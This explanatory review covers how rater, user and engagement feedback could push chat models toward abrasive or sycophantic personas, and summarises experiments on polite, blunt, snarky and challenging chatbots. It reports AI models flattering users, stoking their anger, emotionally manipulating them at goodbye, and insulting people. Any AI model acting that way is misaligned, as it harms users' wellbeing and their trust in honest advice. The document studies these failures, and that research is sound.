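# Audience preferences and abrasive personas in chat models

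## What is an abrasive persona, and how does a chat model get one?

A chat model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Its *persona* is the manner and apparent character it shows across conversations, and its *default persona* is the one people get without changing any settings. Developers shape the default persona partly with the reactions of people who read the model's answers. Some of these people want warmth, some want plain speech, and some enjoy a bit of mockery. An audience's tastes might therefore make a widely used model rude even though nobody at the company intended this.

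An answer that people call "rude" may be blunt, disagree with the user, or show contempt. Suppose a user wants to open a second-hand bookshop, has enough savings for eight months' rent, and asks a chat model whether to sign the lease. A polite answer might be, "What a lovely plan. Eight months can go quickly, though, so you may feel safer with a second income before you sign." A blunt answer might be, "Eight months is short. Find a second income, then sign." An answer that disagrees might be, "I'd advise against this, I'm afraid. Even with a second income, I doubt the shop would cover its rent." A contemptuous answer might be, "Eight months' rent and no other income. Did you plan this on a napkin, or was that too much paperwork?"

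The polite and blunt answers give the same advice, but the blunt one leaves out the softening language, which is all *bluntness* means. *Disagreement* concerns content, and the answer that disagrees rejects the plan while staying courteous throughout. The contemptuous answer makes the same points about the shop as the blunt one but also passes judgment on the person. This makes it *abrasive* (or brash), meaning insulting, mocking, contemptuous or deliberately provocative in manner. A model can be extremely blunt and oppose everything the user hopes for without being abrasive.

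*Edginess* is a willingness to use profanity, taboo humour or provocative opinions. "Eight months is damn all, get a second income" is edgy but friendly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, gives a similar case in which a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing, and nobody is insulted (OpenAI, 2025). Edginess becomes abrasiveness when the joke or opinion is meant to needle the person reading it.

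*Deference* means yielding to the user's wishes, views or status, and an abrasive model can still be deferential. A model that drops its doubts about the lease because the user sounds annoyed is deferential, and if it then praises the plan beyond what the facts support, it is *sycophantic*. A model that insults a user who asked for insults is deferring too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that when a user asks for a roast, the model should generally put the request above the lower-ranking policy against abuse.

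People do not usually keep these qualities apart. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) asked 17 workshop participants to describe current AI systems and then imagine their opposite. For the opposite, participants listed "frank" and "succinct" alongside "insulting" and "mean girls", and the extreme qualities seemed to come to mind most easily. This small group came from university mailing lists and the researchers' own networks, so its answers cannot show what the public thinks, but they do show that someone who asks for a less polite chatbot could mean any of several things. The paper distinguishes three kinds of antagonism: argumentative, where the system opposes the user's beliefs or ideas; personal, where it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character; and adversarial, where it plays against the user in a zero-sum game. Only personal antagonism is abrasive by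 definition. A system can be a good adversary, for example, while staying entirely civil.

### Rude to whom?

In the bookshop example, the model insults the user, but it could insult someone else instead. If the user's sister thinks the shop is a mistake, the model might reply, "Your sister has never taken a risk in her life and can't bear to watch you take one." This reply is contemptuous toward the sister and flattering to the user. If the user gives it a thumbs-up, nobody can tell from the rating whether the user liked the insult or the flattery.

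This combination is plausible. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the flattery came together with "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Anger is often directed at someone who is not in the conversation. In a 2026 study quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships. That figure does not measure how often the sycophancy involved disparaging an absent partner, though conversations about relationships are an obvious place to look for it.

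A model can also be rude about the world in general. In an example on OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's optional personalities, the Cynical personality explains how ants farm fungi, then adds a remark that few readers will take personally: "most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks".

The target also matters for consent, because a user can agree to be the butt of a joke but can't agree on behalf of someone else, such as a sister. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants Claude to have, tells Claude to ignore instructions from a business to demean users "in ways they would not want". This leaves room for users who do want it. Elsewhere, the document says Claude should avoid highly discriminatory jokes and defamatory claims about real people even when the user asks for them.

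### Where developers set a persona

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned to continue all kinds of text and has no consistent manner. Developers first train it on example dialogues, a stage OpenAI describes as fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Whoever writes or selects those responses also sets the manner the model learns. If the examples are courteous, the model learns to be courteous before any audience has reacted to it.

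The next stage is *preference optimisation*, which trains the model to produce the responses that people prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *raters* make *pairwise comparisons*, choosing the better of two answers to the same message. No team of raters could read everything a model writes during training, so developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers by predicting what raters would prefer. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters tend to choose the blunt bookshop answer over the polite one, the reward model will probably learn to score bluntness highly, and the chat model will become blunter even on questions no rater saw. When raters disagree, the reward model still combines their choices into one score.

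Developers usually combine several such scores and choose the weight of each, so they decide how strongly an audience's taste affects the model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind at Meta. One reward model scored helpfulness and another safety, both trained on the judgements of paid annotators. A third predicted whether a user would leave a heart on the answer. The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different versions. For each prompt the model wrote four candidate answers, and the researchers trained it on the best-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

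The *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model reads before the user's message, can shape a persona without any training. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* says these instructions guide tone, level of detail and style across all of an agent's interactions. Changes to them also take effect quickly. When OpenAI decided that the April 2025 update had been a mistake, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the model's behaviour. It began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about another day. A few lines of text can make a model abrasive just as quickly, even if no audience asked for the change. The insulting posts by xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025 followed a change to its instructions.

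*Personality presets* let users choose part of a chat model's persona. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the April update, acknowledged that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". ChatGPT's presets include Candid, which OpenAI describes as blunt honesty balanced with support, and Cynical, which is sarcastic and irreverent but "not hostile". When a user worries that a friend read a message an hour ago and hasn't replied, the Efficient preset answers "You are assuming intent from silence." Cynical teases and reassures the same user by saying that people "ghost their own laundry longer than that". By OpenAI's description, even the sharpest preset is edgy but not abrasive. Presets change how ChatGPT communicates, but not its abilities or safety rules.

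Finally, the developer chooses which version to release. It typically has several candidates that differ in their training, and it runs an *A/B test*, giving some of them to a small share of users while other users keep the current model. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one candidate for the April update, known inside the company as HH, stood out in the test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

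Choosing among candidates in this way can change a persona even if the training never used an audience's reactions. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares this to evolution, because even random changes would make the model drift toward whatever retains users if the company kept only the changes that retained them. In practice, developers do not make changes at random, and they look at other measures too, so the drift should be weaker than the comparison suggests. Still, keeping engagement data out of the reward model would not prevent engagement from shaping the persona.

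### Whose reactions count

Paid raters judge which of two answers is better under the developer's guidelines, often for a question that somebody else asked. A rater who privately laughs at the napkin joke will still mark it down if the guidelines call for a helpful and harmless answer, and the comparison won't record that the rater found it funny. Cai and colleagues point out that companies may also select raters who agree with their researchers. Han and colleagues make a related complaint, that expert annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about.

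Users who vote or press a button follow no guidelines. On the comparison platform described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, a user sees two answers from unnamed models and picks the left one, the right one, "both good" or "both bad". The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that ChatGPT showed users similar head-to-head choices millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on the results, despite warnings from some staff about overuse. A vote doesn't show why the user preferred an answer, which may have been funnier, shorter or more correct.

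Feedback buttons also pose a problem because users rarely press them. Users left hearts on only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often as a way of saying goodbye. Han and colleagues labelled every message as having a heart or not, so a message that insulted a user got the same label as one that left the user indifferent. Their reward model also distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, since people seldom give them hearts. A thumbs-down button would register displeasure, but only if the offended user pressed it.

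The widest audience is everyone who uses the model and either stays or leaves. It includes people who never press a feedback button, and someone who quits after an insult may show up only in return rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Return rates don't show why people come back, which may be because a model is useful or entertaining or because they have grown dependent on it. People may also leave for reasons unrelated to tone. Han and colleagues warn that retention is hard to model because it happens long after any particular answer. Narrower kinds of behaviour are easier to train on. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* says that the company trains the component that picks a model for each message partly on when users switch models.

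A company can change how much weight it gives each of these audiences as its business does better or worse. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that in late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals" in place of vetting by human professionals.

### From liking to a released model

An audience's taste can make a default persona abrasive only if four things happen in order. First, some people must like abrasiveness. Second, that preference must show up in a signal the developer collects. Third, the signal must change the model. Fourth, the change must survive the developer's review before release.

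User preferences have already helped make one chat model more flattering. ChatGPT users liked agreeable answers, and the April 2025 update added a reward signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some of the company's expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluations and A/B test results were good. Willison (2025) judged that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting those results override the testers whose job was to notice the tone.

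Meta's experiment shows that a small amount of positive feedback can change a model. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on heart reactions received 28% more of them, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The researchers found that its tone had become more "positive and bubbly" in general, so users who had never left a heart got the cheerful version too. In principle, a small group that enjoyed insults might affect everyone in the same way, but only if its members had a button they pressed when a model mocked them and the people offended by the mockery didn't object.

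Review is the hardest step to predict because it depends on what the reviewers are looking for. At Meta, the model trained to earn heart reactions also began saying goodbye for no reason, and the researchers treated this as a limit on how far they would push that training. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when an A/B test looks good. A model that insulted its users would presumably be easier to catch than one that flattered them, since testers tend to notice when they are insulted. Testers may be slower to notice contempt for somebody else, and a company whose owner wants an abrasive model might see no reason to block one.

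## Do people like rude, blunt or challenging chatbots?

Most participants in experiments prefer a chatbot that is polite and takes their side. A minority prefer one that argues with them, and some enjoy swearing or sarcasm. On average, though, people like a machine much less when it is snide or insulting towards them. The evidence on abrasive chatbots is thin because researchers have tested bluntness and disagreement far more often than contempt. Disliking a machine also does not reliably make people stop using it.

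### Blunt, polite or letting it slip

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 American adults to act out scenarios, such as being about to order fries and a Coke after deciding to follow a doctor's advice to eat less salt and fat. Participants told their plans to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which objected in one of three styles. The *direct* version gave an order, such as "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The *polite* version said something like "I respect your choice" and asked whether the user had considered a salad. The third version used *verbal leakage*, the researchers' term for seeming to let a criticism slip and then softening it, as in "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle." It then made a gentle suggestion.

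Each participant had two conversations with a chatbot that used the same style in both. One was about a personal choice (food, sleep or money) and the other was about a choice that affects society (travel, water use or civic involvement). The chatbot opposed the user's plan in every style, so the experiment compared different ways of disagreeing. Participants rated statements such as "The message made me feel angry" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also wrote about whether the chatbot had affected their intentions. A researcher who did not know which style each participant had seen then judged whether the participant meant to change their plan.

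| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Feeling that the message threatened their freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.45 | 3.00 |
| Answers showing an intention to change course | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants found the polite chatbot more persuasive than the direct one (*d* = 0.81) and the leaking one (*d* = 0.44). It also made them less angry (0.70 and 0.64, respectively) and felt less like a threat to their freedom (0.77 and 0.90). Some participants described what psychologists call *reactance*, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be limiting their choices. One wanted to stay up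 watching television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that the chatbot was right.

These feelings were mild, however. Even the direct chatbot's anger score is on the "disagree" side of the scale, and so is the polite chatbot's score for persuasiveness. The researchers also counted each person's two conversations as separate observations, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The polite chatbot's lead would probably hold up under a stricter analysis, but the leaking chatbot's advantage over the direct one in persuasiveness (*d* = 0.37) might not.

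The polite chatbot bored participants, who called it "bland", "monotone" and "generic". One expected to forget what it had said. The leaking chatbot reminded one participant of a "sarcastic friend", while others found it "snarky", "crass" or "rude". The researchers had not designed any of the styles to be insulting. Cox and colleagues conclude that leakage is the more engaging style, based on the written comments and its higher ratings for surprise (*d* = 0.63 against politeness). But the styles scored about the same when participants rated whether the message had grabbed their attention and made them stop and think.

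It is also unclear whether people enjoyed the snark. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with thousands of users in which filler words and interjections made a voice assistant more engaging, so the "um" and "uh" may explain much of the appeal.

The direct chatbot is an imperfect test of bluntness for a similar reason. The published examples of its messages are orders without explanations, whereas some of the polite messages explain why the alternative would be healthier or greener. The blunt answer about the bookshop lease, by contrast, mentioned that eight months is short. People who bristle at "You should not" might accept a blunt sentence that includes a reason, but participants in this experiment were not shown one.

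### A challenge or a pat on the back

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested disagreement more cleanly in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation and discuss it with three assistants. The sycophantic assistant supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. All three used the same model and the same instructions about tone, so the challenging assistant was not told to be ruder than the others. Participants knew the assistants only as Models A, B and C. They had a three-turn conversation with each, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

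The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6% of participants. The effect size, *w*, measures how far the choices depart from an even three-way split. It was 0.46, just below the conventional threshold of 0.5 for a large effect. The paper's test statistic implies that one of the other assistants got 125 votes and the other 102, so about 20% or 25% of participants chose the one that challenged them. The result did not depend detectably on what people discussed or which assistant they tried first.

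People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say theirs was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than anyone else to say theirs gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

People's stated preferences for a chatbot can differ from their choices after trying one. In a separate study for the same paper, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when discussing a problem. Those who rated a conversation with someone close to them cared much more about understanding (*d* = 0.77) and validation (*d* = 0.64) than those who rated a conversation with an AI system. Yet when other participants compared real assistants, those who chose the sycophantic one gave feeling understood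 as one of their main reasons.

A fifth to a quarter of users is a large audience for disagreement. This does not show that the same people would enjoy contempt, because the challenging assistant only questioned their reasoning.

A machine can also challenge people by competing with them. Crystal Lee of Shantou University and Yung-Cheng Shen of National Taiwan Normal University showed 634 people a fitness robot in a simulated online shop, presented as a servant, a partner or a competitor. People were most willing to buy the servant and least willing to buy the competitor, as Dolan (2026) reports in *How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy*. The competitor made them feel threatened, which weakened their sense of being in charge. Lee and Shen explain this with social dominance theory, according to which people like clear hierarchies and expect to rank above their tools. In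 another experiment, with 637 people, a rounded body made a competitor robot less threatening, while the servant's shape made little difference.

The partner did almost as well as the servant. Buyers may therefore have disliked rivalry more than they valued deference, but Dolan gives no effect sizes to check this. Highly motivated people were an exception, because they sought out AI that challenged their abilities. A challenger can be civil, though, so this is weak evidence of a taste for rudeness. Being willing to buy a product in a simulated shop is also different from enjoying its company every day.

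### Snark, insults and swearing

Few experiments have let a machine be openly unpleasant to the person using it. Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) came close in *Robots with Attitudes*. They gave a humanoid robot either an agreeable or a disagreeable personality, both generated by a language model, and 63 people played a drawing game with it. In each of twelve rounds, the player had 30 seconds to sketch an object while the robot commented and tried to guess it. A correct guess earned the player a point, so the player and robot had to cooperate. The agreeable robot encouraged the player and gave a thumbs-up when it guessed correctly. The disagreeable robot was snarky, and after a wrong guess it put its hands to its face and shook its head with an angry expression.

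Players rated the disagreeable robot 2.48 for likeability and the agreeable one 3.8, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations and far larger than any Cox and colleagues found between their milder chatbots. Players also felt less safe with the disagreeable robot. But the robot's manner had no detectable effect on their motivation or their scores, which averaged 6.39 points with the disagreeable robot and 6.6 with the other. They spent slightly longer with the disagreeable robot, about 17 minutes against 15 and a half, though this could easily be chance. Becker and colleagues suggest that players knew they were in an experiment with a robot and could dismiss its remarks as humour. The study had enough players to detect large effects but not small ones, so the disagreeable robot may still have discouraged people a little.

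In an online test before the game, 66 people read a conversation with one of the two personalities and used a slider to rate how much they would like it as a teammate, with zero as the neutral point. The agreeable chatbot averaged 0.25 and the snarky one −0.11, but opinions of the snarky one varied more (a standard deviation of 0.75 against 0.53). With an average so near zero and such a wide spread, some readers must have been quite keen on it. Others may have disliked it partly because it showed little interest in the game it was supposed to be playing.

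A similar problem affects experiments on the strength of a chatbot's personality. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) had 150 American adults plan a day trip to New York with a chatbot that expressed its personality at a low, medium or high level. The researchers varied five traits together: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The medium version had a median likeability of 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the low version (*r* = 0.38) and 4.3 for the high one (*r* = 0.31). Both effect sizes are medium by convention. People were also more inclined to adopt the medium version than the low one (5.5 against 4.0 out of 7, *r* = 0.32).

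The low version was designed to be disagreeable, but also reserved, disorganised and easily upset, and any of these traits might have put people off. An earlier experiment by Völkel and Kaya, which Rahman and Desai cite, varied agreeableness more specifically. Most users, however agreeable they were themselves, liked the disagreeable chatbots less. In the travel experiment, people also liked the high version less than the medium one, even though the high version was the warmest and most outgoing. Someone who complains that a chatbot is too bubbly may therefore simply want a calmer one.

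People react better to swearing than to insults. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (Shippy, Zhang and Fitter, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot insulted people, cheated or cursed during a card game. The insults and cheating left people with bad feelings that lasted after the game, but the cursing amused them.

To study swearing in more detail, Shippy and colleagues showed 76 American students videos of a robot that bumped into a table, knocked over a cup or dropped a pen. In different versions it stayed silent, said something like "Oops", or swore. Students found the swearing robot the funniest and felt closest to it, but they liked the milder robot slightly better and felt less discomfort with it. Much of the difference in likeability and discomfort came from a single curse with religious connotations in the table scene. Without that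 scene, the researchers found no significant difference on either measure between swearing and mild exclamations. Two follow-ups, one online with 98 adults from the wider population and one in person with 52 people on a campus, also found few differences between the two.

In all these scenes the robot swore at its own clumsiness, which is edgy but not abrasive. The card game suggests that people make the same distinction when they are the ones playing.

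Reactions to sarcasm depend partly on what people think the machine is for. Lee and Shen had 643 people interact with AI products that used either friendly humour or sarcasm and teasing. According to Dolan, sarcasm made AI in a servant role much less appealing, because people expected a servant to be deferential. It did little harm to AI in a partner role, because people took the jokes as banter between equals. Developers mostly offer chat models as assistants, which is closer to the servant role, so a sarcastic default might annoy people who would enjoy the same jokes from a character they thought of as a friend.

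### The case for antagonistic AI

Cai and colleagues argue that discomfort can be worth having. They say people sometimes benefit from an antagonist in education, therapy and investment consulting. They worry that training models on users' immediate reactions to an answer may favour the response that causes the least discomfort, even when another would do the user more good.

The researchers tried antagonistic models themselves. They prompted existing models to act as "Debbie Downer", which harshly criticises every idea the user offers, and to play a game in which the user must creatively agree with personal insults. One researcher found that Debbie Downer improved their brainstorming and kept using it at work. Another described a personal difficulty to an antagonistic model, which replied, in effect, that the researcher had better things to do. The researcher put down the phone and did something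 else. Ordinary GPT-4 answered the same problem with sympathy and a bulleted list, which kept the researcher in the conversation longer but did not relieve their distress.

These anecdotes come from the people proposing the idea, and some of the results were alarming. Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, told one of them that "quitting smoking is a stupid idea". In the phone story, however, the rude answer was useful partly because it ended the conversation. Measures of engagement would miss this possible benefit.

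Under the proposal, users should opt in, and designers should consider whether someone is in a fit state for antagonism before exposing them to it. The hostility should also be part of a role or story, as when a young person practises dealing with a difficult character. Cai and colleagues suspect that the benefits depend on users being in control. The players in the drawing game had not asked for a snarky robot, so its poor ratings are weak evidence that people would dislike a chatbot they chose for its harshness.

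An exercise study by Rea and others, cited by Cox and colleagues, offers some indirect support. An impolite robot made people feel more competitive and work harder, while a polite one seemed friendly but sometimes insincere. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested the proposal directly by recruiting people who want an insulting chatbot, giving half of them a civil one, and comparing how the two groups fare over several weeks.

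### Why people keep talking to something they dislike

Politeness helps with persuasion because people can take advice without feeling pushed. It does less for engagement, which rises whenever something holds a user's attention or provokes a reply, because irritation can do both. Whether people come back depends on many things besides tone.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, show that people can engage more with a chatbot without enjoying it more. They tested popular companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and found that the apps answered 37% of goodbyes with an emotionally manipulative message. Some of these messages appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something interesting still to come. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity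 after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because the messages made them curious or angry, not because they enjoyed the conversation more.

The same tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. De Freitas and colleagues did not test insults, but anger at an insult could plausibly work in much the same way. Someone who sends three angry replies makes the conversation longer but may never open the app again.

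Counting messages can also hide a preference. In the travel experiment, people exchanged an average of 24.6 turns with the low-personality chatbot and about 23 with each of the others, even though they liked the medium version best. They probably kept talking because they had an itinerary to finish, whatever they thought of the chatbot. The drawing game also had twelve rounds regardless of the robot's manner. Similarly, people who use a chat model for work may put up with a manner they would not tolerate in a companion.

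### What a short session leaves out

Participants in the experiment on polite and direct advice spent about eight minutes on the whole study, including the questionnaires. Sarcasm that is still novel after eight minutes may grate by the twentieth conversation. Users could also come to like it more as it becomes familiar, since friends often tease each other in terms that would offend a stranger. Ratings from a first meeting cannot show which effect would be stronger.

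The stakes were also low. Someone who only imagines wanting a burger has little reason to feel hurt or grateful when a chatbot criticises the order. Criticism of a real marriage or business plan might produce stronger reactions of both kinds.

These experiments also leave out contempt for people outside the conversation, such as the sister who doubts the bookshop. The closest evidence is an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which tested whether sycophancy turns users against the people they are in conflict with. Among 1,099 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral one did. But the researchers had told the assistant to support the user and not to disparage anybody, so it is still unknown whether people enjoy hearing a chatbot insult their opponents.

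People did not seem to warm to being challenged over time, at least over three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant were to have twelve conversations with it about personal matters. Users of the sycophantic assistant consistently felt more understood than users of the other two and found their conversations more helpful. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions afterwards than users of the neutral assistant (*d* = 0.20), so the assistant people rated highest was not clearly the best for them.

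Being challenged did not drive people away, either. About 16% of those with an assistant did not finish all twelve sessions, with no significant difference between the three assistants. But the researchers paid a $10 bonus for finishing, an incentive to stay that users of ordinary chatbots don't have.

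## Do tastes in tone differ by age, gender, education and country?

Tastes in tone differ a little between groups. Men and people with graduate degrees are less likely than others to ask for a polite chatbot. Younger and older people favour different models, and so do Britons and Americans. These are average differences, and a person's age or country is a poor guide to the tone they will like. Most of the research concerns politeness, warmth or overall preference, so it reveals little about who would enjoy insults.

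### Who asks for politeness

PRISM is a collection of survey answers and chatbot conversations from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked them to imagine giving an AI model its core principles and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and any behaviour they did not want to see. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked these answers for about 50 values, noting whether each person wanted a value, wanted its opposite or had mixed feelings.

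Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, and 22% (331 people) asked for politeness. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people requested. The politeness category covers respect and kindness as well as objections to condescension, harsh language and slang, so it includes people who would welcome a blunt answer as long as the chatbot didn't talk down to them.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then used regression to estimate how much each group differed from other respondents, holding characteristics such as age and employment constant. The table shows some of these differences in percentage points.

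| Request | Men | People with a graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness and support | −12.5 | −8.8 |
| Politeness | −5.6 | −11.2 |
| Truthfulness | no clear difference | +10.7 |
| Caution and critical thinking | no clear difference | +11.9 |
| Several viewpoints | no clear difference | +6.8 |

If half the respondents were men, the gender gap would mean that about 19% of men and 25% of women asked for politeness, so most of both groups did not mention it. No age group or world region asked for politeness significantly more or less often than the rest.

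Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that society teaches men to use communication to get things done and women to use it to build relationships. The gap for graduates may have arisen simply because answers averaged only 40 words, so people who asked for sources and admissions of uncertainty had less room to ask for politeness. Graduates did ask for truthfulness, caution and several viewpoints more often than other people. This explanation works less well for men, who were not significantly more likely to request any of the values in the analysis and may just have asked for less.

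### How firm are these gaps?

The regressions were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not predicted any patterns in advance. They tested 13 values against ten characteristics, most with several categories, so chance alone would produce some apparent differences. A common safeguard is to divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of outcomes, which here gives about 0.004. The politeness gap for men (*p* = 0.019) does not meet this threshold. The gap for graduates meets it with the figures in the paper's main text (11 points, *p* < 0.001) but not with those in the appendix (9 points, *p* = 0.006). Men's lower interest in friendliness meets it with either set of figures.

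Interpreting the answers also took judgement. A second person independently coded a tenth of them, and the two coders' agreement was moderate, at 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They differed notably over what counted as friendliness, the category with the largest gap for men. This makes the size of the gap uncertain, but it is not a reason to dismiss the finding, because random disagreement of this kind usually makes a real gap look smaller.

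The biggest problem is that people wrote down whatever came to mind first, so failing to mention a trait does not mean they reject it. Someone who has only used courteous chatbots may take courtesy for granted and never think to rule out insults, even if an insulting chatbot would make them furious. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale were surprised that so many respondents requested politeness when most models already provide it.

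### Guardrails and "political correctness"

People disagreed more openly about *guardrails*, the restrictions on what a model will say or do. Of the 162 people who mentioned them, 106 wanted them, 38 opposed them and 18 had mixed feelings. Supporters mostly wanted to prevent harm. Opponents complained of "censorship", "political correctness" and "watered down" answers, and some wanted the truth even if "it hurts". Many of those with mixed feelings wanted a warning that they could override.

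Men who mentioned guardrails were about 26 points less likely than others to be clearly in favour. Without the mixed answers, the gap shrank to 21 points and was just short of statistical significance. People who called themselves very familiar with language models were also less favourable, by 23 or 24 points, and this gap was significant with or without the mixed answers. Both comparisons are based on no more than 162 people.

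Objections to political correctness are mainly about content. Someone who wants a model to discuss taboo subjects may still expect it to be courteous, so these objections are closer to a taste for edginess than for abrasiveness. However, one respondent wanted models to allow "supposed 'hate speech'", which could mean contempt for people outside the conversation.

### What people choose

PRISM also recorded which answers people preferred when they talked to real models. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, used these choices and four other datasets to study human-like tone. Their measure relies on GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable a piece of text is after "He said" or "She said" and how probable it is after "It said":

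human-like tone = log [P(text after "He said" or "She said") ÷ P(text after "It said")]

"Hello!" scores above zero because it is more likely to come from a person than from a thing, while computer code scores below zero. "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe" sounds more human than "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe."

In all five datasets, the answers people preferred sounded slightly less human than the ones they rejected. The difference was largest in PRISM, at about 4%. But people preferred more human-sounding greetings, by about 3%. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

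This is compatible with the gender gap in requests for politeness, because a polite answer need not sound human. A solicitor's letter, for example, can be polite but impersonal. Both answers about Lilongwe are courteous. The two qualities do overlap a little, because answers that sounded human also tended to sound warm (a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match).

The two analyses of PRISM agree where they cover the same quality. In the written answers, 131 people wanted a model to seem human and 76 did not. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no significant differences between these groups by gender, age or familiarity with language models, but with so few people they could have missed a sizeable gap. Their estimate for men is compatible with anything from 20 points less support for human-likeness to 11 points more.

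People's requests and choices can also differ because tone is only one reason to choose an answer. Cheng and colleagues do not list education among the characteristics they tested, so their result does not show whether graduates are more willing than others to choose a less polite answer.

If two answers are equally polite, a person's choice between them cannot show whether that person likes politeness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), from Meta, shows that this is a general problem with preference data. In representative samples from five countries, with 15,000 people in all, human preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models. The researchers concluded that the usual ways of collecting preferences miss much of this variety because the answers on offer are too alike. Their finding concerns differences in values, but the same problem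 could easily hide an audience for brusque answers.

### Age, politics and ethnicity

Another approach is to ask which models each group prefers overall. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this with HUMAINE, a project run by Prolific, which recruits people for research. They had 23,404 people in the UK and the US compare 28 models. To get enough people of each kind, they recruited 22 groups, such as Americans aged 18 to 34, Black Britons and Republicans.

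Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and for task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust. Petrova and colleagues gave each model a general score, with adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. This let them estimate the three influences separately.

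A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people, who ranked it first in both countries.

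The shifts in rank do not show that younger people want a different tone. Participants chose what to talk about, so the age groups may have tested the models on different things. They may also have judged the models on speed, length or accuracy rather than tone. Older people declared more ties overall (12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group). On communication style, the tie rate was similar at every age, between 17% and 20%, but on task performance it rose from 32% among the youngest to 39% among the oldest. Older people seem to have found it harder than younger people to tell which model was more useful, but about as easy to tell which had the better communication style.

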